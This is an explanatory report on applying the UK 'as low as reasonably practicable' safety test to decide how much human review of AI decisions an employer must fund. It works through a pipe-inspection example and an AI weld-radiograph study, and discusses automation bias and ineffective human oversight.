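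The limits on individual risk could still override all of this. If the million scans were one year's work and the same 1,000 workers bore all the risk, each worker's average risk of death would be 2.8 in 1,000 a year, well inside the unacceptable band. Reviewing every scan would only halve it to 1.4 in 1,000, which is still too high. The company would need a better AI system, better reviewers or some other protection, such as keeping people away from the pipes, before it could rely on a calculation of the cost of checks.

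### What employers would do without the duty

HSE attributes £111,200 of the £2,264,000 cost of a death at work to the employer, about 5%, and £140,900 to the government. Nearly all the rest falls on the people who die and those close to them. Reviewing a scan in the riskiest group prevents harm worth £113.20 on average but saves the employer only £5.56, so a company that considered only its own finances would not pay £25 for the review.

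Employers bear a larger share of the cost when the harm is less serious. They bear 17% of the average cost of a non-fatal injury and 20% of the cost of a case of ill health. HSE puts their share at £4.6 billion of the £24.6 billion total for all work-related injury and ill health in 2024/25. Employers therefore have the weakest financial incentive to pay for checks, in proportion to the harm, where an error could be fatal.

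These figures are averages, and some companies would lose more. If a fatal burst would also do £500,000 of damage to the plant, each review in the riskiest group would save the company an average of £25 in damage. Subtracting this saving would bring the review's net cost to zero, so the company would have no grounds for refusing it. A company whose AI system endangers people but not its own property would not get this saving from review.

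*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes the same problem across the whole economy. In its model, firms gain from using unverified AI output while other people bear part of the risk, so each firm can rationally verify too little.

A firm that bears only a small share of the harm may even invest nothing. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that relies on an automated checker and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff able to find errors without it. In the paper's illustration, the organisation spends nothing unless it bears at least 6.1% of the harm from errors, or 3.4% if the checker's breakdowns tend to last longer. The inputs are illustrative, so it is a coincidence that a British employer's 5% lies between these figures. The model still gives a reason not to assume that firms will do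 some checking voluntarily and that a legal duty would only add a little more.

### Ranking cases instead of setting a rate

The rule gives different percentages for different AI systems, because the 1% and 10% in the example depend on how risk is distributed across the company's scans. Checking the same percentage of every kind of decision would waste most of the reviewers' time. If the company picked 10% of its scans at random, it would spend £2.5 million and prevent 0.14 deaths. Checking the riskiest 10% would prevent 0.95 deaths for the same money, almost seven times as many.

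Yu and colleagues prove the general version of this. When reviewers can check only a limited number of cases, the best policy is to start with those where review is expected to save the most. Each further review is then expected to save no more than the one before, so the returns to extra staff diminish.

The ranking should also depend on what the AI system decided. Yu and colleagues study a model that predicts whether the Columbia River, in the north-western United States, will be warm enough to harm migrating salmon. They assume that missing a dangerous day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm three times as much. With a perfect reviewer, costs are lowest if a person checks predictions of "safe" that have more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and predictions of "dangerous" that have more than a 33% chance. Similarly, an engineer at the chemical company should check a pipe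 the system marks as sound at a much lower chance of error than one it marks for replacement, because replacing a sound pipe mostly just wastes the pipe.

The company can rank scans only if it can tell risky ones from safe ones. If it can't, every scan in the example appears to carry the average risk, about 1 in 357,000. The company would then have to review nothing if F were 1 or 3, but everything, at a cost of £25 million, if F were 10. Identifying the riskiest 10,000 scans is worth up to £882,000, even with F at 1, because the company could then spend £250,000 on reviews and prevent harm worth £1,132,000. Identifying risky scans is therefore itself a safety measure, and the company must do it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate.

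The company should also apply the test to one group of decisions at a time. HSE tells inspectors of hazardous installations to compare all options with the same baseline. If the baseline is no review, reviewing every scan costs £25 million and prevents 1.4 deaths, worth £3.17 million. The ratio is 7.9, so with F at 10 the whole programme passes the test. But the cheap, effective reviews of the riskiest scans bring down the overall ratio. The last 900,000 reviews have a ratio of 22 and would fail if the company tested them separately.

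Testing each group of decisions separately better fits the idea of reducing a risk until the next reduction costs grossly more than it is worth, and it fits the reasoning about the roadways in Edwards. A company could abuse this approach by dividing its decisions into thousands of tiny groups until the risk in each looked negligible. Using the ratio of cost to benefit guards against this, because the ratio stays the same however many identical decisions are in the group.

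### Is the floor also the optimum?

The minimum for human review is at the cost-benefit optimum only if F is 1. If F is higher, the company has to make some reviews that cost more than they are worth by the official values. In *ALARP*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to resolve this apparent conflict between the test and cost-benefit analysis.

The conflict is large in the million-decision example. With F at 1, the company's reviews have a net benefit of £882,000. With F at 3, it also reviews the second group, spending £2.25 million to prevent harm worth £1.02 million. Reviewing both groups costs £2.5 million and prevents harm worth £2.15 million, so by HSE's values, society would be about £350,000 better off if the company reviewed nothing.

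Anyone who calls such a floor "socially optimal" therefore has to justify the factor. A low official value of a statistical life justifies it only until the company corrects that value. With the American value and F at 1, reviewing the second group prevents harm worth £4.8 million for £2.25 million, so the 10% floor becomes the optimum.

Fairness might also justify a floor above F = 1. Geistfeld, in volume 76 of the *New York University Law Review*, argues that ordinary cost-benefit rules leave people inadequately compensated for certain risks of death that they did not consent to. Geistfeld would correct this by giving safety more weight than economic interests in the duty of care, and argues that this rule still satisfies modern welfare economics. On that view, a floor above F = 1 can be optimal when the people at risk never agreed to the danger, as with the chemical company's neighbours.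 The argument depends on how much compensation is missing, so it does not by itself justify round numbers like 3 or 10.

The review inequality can also set the minimum too low, because it includes only the benefit of catching errors that day. Engineers who check scans regularly stay in practice, which matters if the AI system fails. A regulator could allow for this by setting a minimum detection rate as well as a minimum number of reviews. Gan and Gan test a requirement that staff be able to find at least half of all errors whenever the automated checker is unavailable. With the two weaker checkers in their illustration, an organisation that bears the full cost of errors meets this requirement at no extra expense, because it would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, meeting the requirement adds about 15% to its costs. The requirement costs more with better technology because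 the organisation would otherwise let more of its staff's skill lapse.

### When a review does harm

So far g has been zero, but reviews can cause accidents as well as prevent them. An engineer may overrule the AI system when it is right and keep a corroded pipe in service. Waiting for the engineer may also leave a bad pipe in use for another week. When g is included, the threshold is

q* = (c ÷ F + g) ÷ (d × H)

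In this formula, F reduces the weight of the cost of review but not of the harm it causes. Suppose that one review in a million causes a death, so g is £2.26. With F at 10, including this harm raises the threshold from 1 in 453,000 to about 1 in 238,000. As F rises further, the threshold falls towards 1 in 500,000 but never below it. Reviewing decisions with a lower risk than that would kill more people than it saved, so no value of F can justify it.

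Yu and colleagues derive a related condition for accuracy. Handing a set of cases to a reviewer makes the final decisions more accurate only if the reviewer is right more often than the AI system on those cases. In their river data, the break-even point was 93% by the formula and between 90% and 95% when measured. The condition counts all errors equally, so a less accurate reviewer could still be useful if they caught the most dangerous ones. A reviewer who was accurate enough to improve the decisions of an early version of a system may therefore make those of a later, more accurate version worse.

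### Which inputs matter most?

When g is zero, doubling the cost of a review has the same effect on the threshold as halving d, H or F. The inputs differ in how widely they vary and how hard they are to measure. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the share of scans that the company must review.

| Change | F = 1 | F = 3 | F = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Review costs £5 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
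| Review costs £100 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Reviewers catch 10% of errors | None | 1% | 1% |
| Reviewers catch 90% of errors | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Every risk is 10 times higher | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Every risk is 10 times lower | None | 1% | 1% |

The company can get the cost of a review from its payroll and measure the detection rate by giving engineers scans with known defects. The risk q is the most troublesome input because it can easily be wrong by a factor of 10. An error that large can change the minimum from 1% of scans to 10% or none when F is 1, and from 10% to all or 1% when F is 3 or 10.

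The cost of a review and the share of errors it catches also depend on each other. A £5 glance that catches 10% of errors and a £25 check that catches 50% have the same ratio of cost to detection, so they give the same threshold. But the glance leaves more people in danger, so the company would have to consider whether a longer check was reasonably practicable. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that each extra hour of review removes fewer errors than the last and that some errors remain however long the reviewer looks. If so, the company needs to apply the test to the length of each review as well as the number of reviews.

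The rule perversely requires less review when reviewers are worse at catching errors. If the engineers catch only 10% of errors, the threshold at F = 1 moves to about 1 in 9,000, and the company need not review even its riskiest scans. Employing careless reviewers would not necessarily let a firm escape the duty, because raising the detection rate from 10% to 50% is itself a safety measure. This improvement is worth about £91 for each scan in the riskiest group, so the company would have to pay for training, better displays or rest breaks unless they cost more than F times that amount.

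The cost of a review also rises when reviewers are busy, because time spent on one case delays every case behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team as a queue and find that the average wait is proportional to ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, if the mix of work stays the same. Raising that share from 80% to 95% makes the average wait almost five times as long. It is then rational for reviewers to check only riskier cases and to spend less time on each one.

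A company might try to use this as a defence. If congestion doubled the cost of a review to £50, the threshold at F = 1 would rise from 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 23,000. Delay counts as a sacrifice under the ALARP test, but the company decides how many reviewers to employ. It should be able to rely on the higher cost only if hiring more reviewers would be grossly disproportionate, or while it recruits and trains them.

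### When the risk is poorly known

As with any uncertain risk, the company should use the average of the plausible values for q. Suppose a batch of 10,000 scans comes from an unfamiliar type of pipe, and the risk per scan is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 20,000, so the company has to review the whole batch even if F is 1.

It may be worth paying to find out more before reviewing the batch. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called value of information to decide how much to spend. The analyst calculates the expected cost of the best decision on present knowledge, then the expected cost if a test first revealed more about the AI system's reliability. The difference is the most that the test is worth.

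For the unfamiliar pipes, a perfect test would have an even chance of showing that the risk is only 1 in a million. The company could then save £250,000 on reviews while accepting about £11,000 in expected harm. An even chance of this net saving makes the test worth up to about £119,000. If the test could not change the company's decision, it would be worth nothing, however uncertain the risk was. Di Francesco and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating tests where the results are most likely to affect a decision, which may not be where the uncertainty is greatest.

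A system needs a long record without errors to show that its error rate is low. Lonkar calculates that it would have to handle about 2,995 independent cases without an error before anyone could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1 in 1,000. By the same formula, the chemical company would need about 136,000 unreviewed decisions without a death to show that the risk of a death was below 1 in 45,000. With F at 10, it would need about 1.36 million.

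The company can assess q without waiting to see whether anyone dies by splitting it into the chance that the system passes a bad pipe and the chance that a bad pipe then kills someone. If engineers estimate the second at 1 in 100, the company needs to show only that the system passes a bad pipe in fewer than about 1 in 450 scans. Around 1,355 error-free scans of pipes whose true condition it knows would show this with 95% confidence. The scans must be independent, though, because a thousand scans of the same length of pipe would provide very little information about the rest of the plant. Lonkar warns that treating similar documents as separate evidence can seriously understate the uncertainty.

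The 95% limit is cautious, and a calculation that uses averages needs less evidence. If the company starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, its average estimate of the error rate after n error-free scans is 1 ÷ (n + 2), so about 450 scans would be enough. A company that has to defend itself in court would be wise to collect more, because the result depends heavily on the starting assumption.

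Firms can use an AI system's confidence scores to estimate q only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that outputs with a reported 1% chance of error are wrong about 1% of the time. Yu and colleagues show how hard it is to achieve the necessary precision. They trained a separate model on 1,195 past cases to estimate when their river predictor would be wrong. It ranked errors slightly better than the predictor's own confidence did, but following its advice led to a greater loss, equivalent to 0.57 reviews per day, against 0.42 for a simple confidence rule. It sent 44% of days to a reviewer, compared with 31% for the simple rule. The new model had to judge whether the risk was above or below 1%, and it had few examples to learn from. For a possible death, the threshold is about 450 times lower than 1%, even with F at 1.

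There may be no reliable estimate of q for entirely unfamiliar cases. Yu and colleagues added a safeguard that detects conditions unlike the training data and sets the chance of error to at least 50%. When they applied the system to ten other river stations, the safeguard sent every case for review. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but that result assumes that reviewers never made mistakes and had unlimited time. With the same safeguard, the chemical company would have to check every scan from a new site at first, which is possible only if it has enough capable engineers.

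The company also needs to check some of the scans it considers safe, since its ranking may miss certain kinds of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the use of AI to flag mistakes in the main American food benefit programme. If the AI flags 60% of the errors it can detect, 17 jurisdictions meet their target by reviewing only the flagged cases. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases raises the number to 25, because people find types of error that the AI cannot detect. The chemical company could check a random sample of its 900,000 low-risk scans. Because its engineers catch only half of the harmful errors, it should double the number they find in the sample before deciding that the rest need no review.

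## What does a worked case of AI inspection show?

Di Francesco and colleagues calculated what it would cost to rely on an AI system that reads X-ray images of welds, and asked when the risk from using it would be ALARP. Such a system does much the same job as the one that marks the chemical company's pipe scans. Three of the five authors list HSE among their affiliations, but the study is not HSE guidance.

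A bad weld can make a pipe leak or a pressure vessel rupture. The study covers three kinds of defect: cracking, porosity (small gas pockets in the metal) and lack of penetration, where the weld metal does not reach the full depth of the joint. Some porosity is acceptable in a pressure vessel, depending on its dimensions, but a crack never is. An inspector may need minutes to examine each X-ray image (radiograph), while an AI system needs almost no time.

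### Three ways to read the images

The study compares three options:

- A human inspector examines every image, at £350 each.
- The AI system examines every image, and the company repairs whatever it flags.
- In a hybrid, the AI system examines every image, and a human inspector examines only those it flags as cracking or lack of penetration.

Repairs cost £1,000 for a crack, £3,000 for lack of penetration and £500 for porosity. Missing a defect costs far more. Di Francesco and colleagues assume that about three-quarters of failures are minor, such as leaks, and cost around £50,000, while the rest are major and cost £240,000 on average. The average failure therefore costs £97,500. They count this full amount for each missed case of lack of penetration, half of it for each missed crack and a tenth for each missed case of porosity, as if every missed defect led to a failure.

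In the test, the AI system classified 246 radiographs. Of the 77 sound welds, it passed 72, flagged four as porous and flagged one as cracked. It recognised 62 of the 64 cracked welds and classified the other two as sound. It recognised all 60 welds that lacked penetration. It made the most errors on the 45 porous welds, of which it recognised 37, classified seven as sound and classified one as lacking penetration.

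A score of 60 out of 60 doesn't prove that the system never misses a lack of penetration. The estimate therefore starts from the assumption that all error rates are equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary image for each of the four answers the system could give. After 60 correct answers, the system is expected to call about 1 in 64 of these welds sound.

The expected cost per image, including repairs and failures, depends on the true state of the weld:

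| True state of the weld | Human inspector | AI system alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds because the company pays for few inspections and the inspector prevents some unnecessary repairs. Human inspection is cheapest for every kind of defect because even a few missed defects cost more than the inspections.

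Nobody knows in advance which welds are defective, so the best choice depends on how common defects are. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the hybrid is cheapest overall when at least about 84.5% of welds are sound. The threshold is 82.4% if every defect is porosity and 87.2% if every defect is cracking. The published costs for porosity seem to contain an error, since they match 30 correct answers rather than the 37 in the test data. Using 37 lowers the 84.5% threshold to about 83.8%.

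Most real welds are well past these thresholds. TWI's industry survey, *Repair statistics of manufacturing and fabrication welding*, found average repair rates of between 1% and 3% in the oil, gas and power sectors. If 97% of welds are sound, the study's figures imply an average cost per image of about £148 for the hybrid, £191 for the AI system alone and £395 for the human inspector. But TWI also recorded peak rates of up to 25% in some locations, typically where welders had limited access or were making difficult types of weld. A company could reasonably use the hybrid for most of its welds and send all the images of awkward joints to an inspector.

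### How much testing is worth paying for?

The company could test the AI system on more images before choosing. Di Francesco and colleagues use the value-of-information method to find the most this testing could be worth. They take many plausible sets of error rates, find the cheapest option for each, and work out how much the company would save on average by knowing the true rates before choosing.

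Better knowledge of the error rates is worth about zero for sound welds, because it is not expected to change the choice. It is worth most for welds with lack of penetration, where the costs of the options are closest. For 100 images of such welds, a perfect test would be worth £5,107, or about £51 an image. If a tester quotes more than that, the company should decide without the test.

A medical example shows that the total value depends on how often the company will use the result. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, examined a model that predicts who will die within 30 days of a heart attack. Doctors could use it to choose patients for more aggressive treatment, or they could give everyone that treatment. In a sample of 500 patients, using the model looked slightly better than treating everyone. When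 the researchers resampled the data 10,000 times, treating everyone did better in 24% of the new samples.

On average, knowing which policy was better would be worth as much as correctly selecting one more patient for treatment in every 2,000 decisions. One hospital might not pay much for that. But the United States has more than 800,000 heart attacks a year, so for a national guideline the value is equivalent to correctly selecting about 400 more patients a year. The researchers thought that collecting more data seemed justified on that scale.

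A real test is never perfect, so it is worth less than this upper limit. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) shows how to value a test of a particular size. The difference can be large. A calculation that uses the weld study's inputs, but is not in the study itself, shows that the AI system would have to classify another 211 images of lack of penetration without an error before the company should expect it to be cheaper than the inspector for those welds. A test on another 100 images would be worth nothing, because even a perfect score could not change the choice.

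The £5,107 may also be too high as an upper limit. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) explains that analysts should separate uncertainty that research can reduce from chance. Testing an AI system can show how often it misses defects, but not whether a particular bad weld will leak or rupture. Recalculating from the study's inputs gives about £5,100 if perfect information reveals both the system's reliability and how much a failure will cost, but about £3,300 if it reveals only the reliability.

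A more basic problem is that the £5,107 applies to welds already known to lack penetration, which a company would not need to inspect. A company has to choose one policy for a mixture of welds. If 97% are sound and the three defects are equally common, the AI system would have to miss more than a quarter of the welds that lack penetration before the human inspector became cheaper than the hybrid. After 60 correct answers out of 60, a miss rate that high is extremely unlikely. At the study's prices, more testing on similar images would therefore have almost no value for choosing between the two.

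*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) notes that it is certainly optimal to stop screening once even perfect information would be worth no more than the next observation costs. The same reasoning applies to testing general-purpose AI models. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a single task in some tests of AI agents uses hundreds of dollars' worth of computation. It recommends ending tests where the results are already precise enough and spending the money on rare events and tasks at the edge of a model's abilities.

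### The misses that nobody checks

In the hybrid, the inspector never sees an image that the AI system classifies as sound. The missed defects are all among those images, so the hybrid leaves as many bad welds in service as the AI system alone. The human review saves money by avoiding unnecessary repairs but prevents no failures, so its detection rate for harmful errors in the review inequality is zero.

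The study does not cover the opposite arrangement, in which an inspector checks the images that the system classifies as sound. If 97% of welds are sound, the system puts about 88% of all images in this group, so checking every one would cost nearly as much as having no AI system. By the study's figures, each £350 check would prevent about £63 of failure costs. Checking only the images the system is least confident about might be worthwhile, but the study has no data on this.

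### The perfect inspector

Di Francesco and colleagues assume that the inspector never makes a mistake. They call this unrealistic, but chose it because it sets the hardest standard for the AI system to meet. In an example from Quality Magazine's *Variances and human factors in radiographic image interpretation*, a qualified reader has only a 20% chance of detecting a flaw of about half a millimetre in inch-thick steel. Larger flaws are easier to see, and *Modelling the radiography of thick section welds* (1999) reports little difference between readers in detecting large planar defects. Some inspections are also dishonest. HSE's *Radiograph duplication and falsification* describes a case in which an inspector noticed duplicate films during the construction of a large steam boiler, and an investigation then uncovered large-scale falsification of weld images.

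The study's result is sensitive to this assumption. At the study's prices, using the AI system alone would cost no more than using an inspector who missed about 1.2% of welds lacking penetration, 3.8% of cracked welds or 17% of porous welds. Ordinary error rates could therefore eliminate the inspector's advantage on defective welds.

The test images are another source of doubt because they come from a public collection in which most welds are defective. *Advancing Welding Defect Detection in Maritime Operations via Adapt-WeldNet* (2025) shows that only about a quarter of the training images are of sound welds. This does not bias the costs in the table, because they are calculated separately for each kind of weld. But the estimate of false alarms, which matters most when nearly all welds are sound, depends on just 77 images. A better AI system would also change the costs. Perri, Spagnolo and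 colleagues (2023), in *Welding defects classification through a Convolutional Neural Network*, reported 99.5% accuracy on the same collection, compared with about 94% in the ALARP study.

### Adding deaths and gross disproportion

Di Francesco and colleagues consider the risk ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. This sets F at 1 and so leaves out gross disproportion. Their failure costs also include no explicit value for a death. Their average failure cost is £97,500, less than a twentieth of the £2,264,000 at which HSE values a death.

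The next table, a recalculation that adds deaths to the study's costs, shows the share of welds that must be sound before the company may replace the human inspector with the hybrid. The table gives the chance of a death from a missed lack of penetration. That chance is half as large for a missed crack and a tenth as large for missed porosity, in line with the study's failure costs. F multiplies only the value of the deaths, not the damage to the company's own property.

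| Chance that a missed lack of penetration kills someone | F = 1 | F = 3 | F = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted (the study) | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 87.2% | 90.6% | 95.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 95.1% | 97.9% | 99.3% |

TWI's average repair rates suggest that between 97% and 99% of welds are sound. At those rates, if the chance of a death is 1 in 100, the company may use the hybrid even when F is 10. If the chance is 1 in 10, it may use the hybrid when F is 1 but must keep the inspector when F is 10. When F is 3, the answer depends on whether more than about 2% of its welds are defective. The same AI system could therefore be acceptable for a pipeline in open country but not for a boiler in a crowded building.

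These thresholds are probably too favourable to the human, because they assume that the inspector is perfect and that every missed defect causes a failure. A company could replace both assumptions with its own data, but a sound calculation might not be enough to let it remove the inspector. The British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing, announcing a workshop report on automated inspection decisions, says that using such systems also depends on the support of insurers and regulators and on how case law develops (BINDT, 2026).

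## Does the test call for a human, and may one be removed?

The ALARP duty is to reduce risk, and a firm can meet it without human review if something else protects people equally well. In the weld study's cheapest arrangement, nobody looked at the welds that the AI system had passed. Whether a firm may do without reviewers depends partly on its other options for reducing the risk, and may also depend on whether it never had reviewers or wants to dismiss the ones it has.

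### Where a reviewer ranks among safeguards

Safety engineers rank safeguards in a hierarchy of controls. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), written for offshore operators, puts designing the hazard out of the plant first, followed by preventing accidents, detecting and controlling them, limiting the harm, and getting people out. The order applies even when two measures reduce the risk equally. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* also prefers robust engineered protection to administrative controls, such as operating instructions and inspection schedules. Human review is an administrative control, because it works only if someone follows a procedure and notices what is wrong.

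Suppose the chemical company's riskiest 10,000 scans all come from one stretch of old pipe, which it could replace with a corrosion-resistant alloy for £800,000. Reviewing the scans would cost £250,000 and prevent half a death on average. Replacing the pipe would prevent nearly one death, worth £2,264,000, so the company should do it even if F is 1. A reviewer would then have almost nothing left to catch.

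HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* gives design measures priority because they are more effective and dependable than procedures. An operator that relies on people as a line of defence must show that they can do the job reliably when required. HSE mentions that long hours and multi-tasking can prevent this.

This makes a second AI system harder to place in the hierarchy. It is equipment, like the alloy pipe, but it may fail without warning on a kind of corrosion missing from its training data. It should rank above an engineer only if the company can show that it is more dependable. The hierarchy therefore strongly supports removing the need for a check, but gives much weaker support for automating the check.

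### Better models, second checks and narrower uses

Suppose the company could halve the risk from every scan by spending £1 million on a better AI system. This would prevent 1.4 deaths, a benefit valued at £3.17 million, so the company would have to buy it even if F were 1. The table assumes that engineers still catch half the harmful errors, although the remaining errors might be harder to spot.

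| Arrangement | Cost | Deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Present system, no reviews | £0 | 2.8 |
| Present system, riskiest 100,000 scans reviewed | £2.5 million | 1.85 |
| Better system, no reviews | £1 million | 1.4 |
| Better system, riskiest 10,000 scans reviewed | £1.25 million | 1.15 |
| Better system, riskiest 100,000 scans reviewed | £3.5 million | 0.93 |

The better system without reviewers is cheaper and safer than the present system with 100,000 reviews. It still fails the test, because reviewing the riskiest 10,000 scans would cost another £250,000 and prevent harm worth £566,000. For the next 90,000 scans, the ratio of cost to benefit is 2.2 with the present system and 4.4 with the better one. If F is 3, the company must review those scans with the present system but may stop once it has the better one.

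Oil & Gas UK calls this option dependence, meaning that an expensive measure may be reasonably practicable on its own but not after a firm has adopted a cheaper one. A company could exploit this by choosing whichever order gave the answer it wanted. HSE's guidance on design, reproduced in *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, recommends starting with the safest practicable option and moving to the next safest only after showing that the first is not reasonably practicable. Here the company would start with the better system and a review of every scan. With F at 3, it could then drop the reviews of all but the riskiest 10,000 scans.

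A second automated check might cost much less than an engineer. Suppose it costs 10p a scan and catches 40% of the present system's harmful errors. For the riskiest 10,000 scans, it would prevent 0.4 deaths for £1,000, so the company would have to adopt it. The value of keeping the engineers as well depends on whether they catch the same errors:

| Errors caught by the engineers and the second check | Extra deaths the engineers prevent | Cost ÷ benefit of the engineers |
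|---|---|---|
| No errors in common | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Overlap only by chance | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Engineers catch everything the second check catches, and a little more | 0.1 | 1.1 |

In the last case, the company could do without the engineers if F were 1, but not if it were 3. It could find out which case it is in by giving the engineers and both AI systems the same scans of pipes whose condition it already knows. The test would also show whether the two AI systems share blind spots, in which case the second would catch far fewer errors.

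The company could also use the AI system for fewer decisions, for example by replacing every pipe the system was unsure about without asking an engineer. At £2,000 a length, this would cost £20 million for the riskiest 10,000 scans, so review is much better value. Automatic caution makes more sense when a false alarm causes little disruption, such as a machine stopping for a few seconds. It also requires a system that can recognise cases it can't handle. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that automated systems often can't do this reliably. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built in a way for it to hand over to a person.

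### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The examples so far assume that engineers catch half of the harmful errors. Reviewers may catch far fewer when they can see the AI system's answer, because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

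If the company's engineers caught only 20% of harmful errors, the review threshold at F = 1 would move from 1 in 45,000 to about 1 in 18,000. The experiment does not directly measure what they would catch, since a wrong rating is not always harmful. The comparison also does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without a suggestion. But nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and people looking for much rarer errors may well be less alert.

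Explanations do not necessarily help reviewers. In a 2021 experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine learning system. Their choices became significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation. A company that adds explanations to its AI system should therefore check whether they lead its reviewers to catch more or fewer errors.

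In a larger experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals make hiring and lending decisions. Some saw an AI system's recommendations and others did not. The researchers used two systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

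Reviewers who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones may do more harm than good. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, 1% of them wrong, and a reviewer overturns 10% of all decisions regardless of whether they are right. The reviewer corrects 10 errors and overturns 990 correct decisions. In the review inequality, g represents this harm, which can outweigh the benefit of catching errors even when each mistaken override does little damage.

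The chemical company can avoid most of this harm by limiting what its reviewers may change, since wrongly replacing a pipe matters much less than wrongly keeping one. The company could let one engineer overrule the system when it passes a pipe, but require a second opinion before anyone keeps a pipe the system has marked for replacement. A lender or a welfare office can't avoid the harm as easily, because either kind of mistake can hurt somebody.

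### Reviewers who cannot say no

Some reviewers let errors through because their employers give them little chance to catch or correct them. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were supposed to check the notices but had targets that rewarded volume, and many processed them without a proper review.

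EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. Under the ALARP test, a company that pays for reviewers but fails to meet one of these conditions has probably ignored a cheap safety measure. Telling managers to stop punishing overrides costs almost nothing and could raise the detection rate more than hiring extra staff would.

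A company still has to find out whether its reviewers are effective. For testing compliance with oversight rules, Langer and colleagues (2025) describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not show whether the oversight works, and experiments, which cost more and have to be tailored to each setting. A checklist would have recorded that Poland's advisers had the power to intervene. For a firm with the burden of proof, the experiment is usually worth the money, because without it the firm has no value for d.

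Relying on reviewers can also make the AI system worse. The EDPS warns that organisations may put less effort into testing if they expect people to catch the mistakes. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. The providers counted on oncologists to notice, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. The hierarchy of controls is meant to prevent this, since a developer who can fix a known fault should not rely on doctors to catch it in each case.

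### When the system knows more than the reviewer

In a 1983 paper that EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), which reports a study published in *Science*, shows how wide this gap can be. The company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed correctly 83% of the time, and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

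On the hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time and a typical physician 36%, so the system must have been right and the physician wrong at least 47% of the time. If physicians replaced the system's diagnosis with their own whenever the two differed, they would make the results much worse.

The study compares physicians with the system and does not test them as reviewers, so it provides very little evidence about the detection rate. The system was wrong in 17% of the hard cases. The physicians' 36% could include all or none of those cases, so they could have correctly diagnosed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the cases the system got wrong. Checking a diagnosis is also a different task from making one. A doctor who could not have diagnosed a rare disease might still notice that the proposed treatment was dangerous for a patient with kidney failure.

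A hospital with such a system should therefore not assume that a doctor's signature on every diagnosis makes patients safer. It could test doctors on a mix of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses, and count both the errors they catch and the correct diagnoses they overturn. If general review did more harm than good, the hospital could have doctors check only for particular dangers, such as drug interactions, and leave the diagnosis alone.

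### Dismissing reviewers to save money

A company that already has reviewers may want to argue that they are no longer worth their cost. Engineers call this kind of argument reverse ALARP. Oil & Gas UK gives the example of a safeguard that has stopped working on an installation with only a few years left. The operator claims that the cost of restoring it is now grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance rejects such arguments on the grounds that the operator installed the safeguard, so repairing or replacing it must be good practice. The exception is when the original reason for the safeguard has changed, for instance because the hazard has gone.

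HSE's position is similar but less absolute. In its note for inspectors of hazardous installations, HSE says that relaxing control measures "will be exceptional". Its examples are new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, and a significant fall in the number of people at risk. Under HSE's more permissive 2001 principles, a duty-holder may relax controls in response to changed circumstances, provided the risks remain ALARP.

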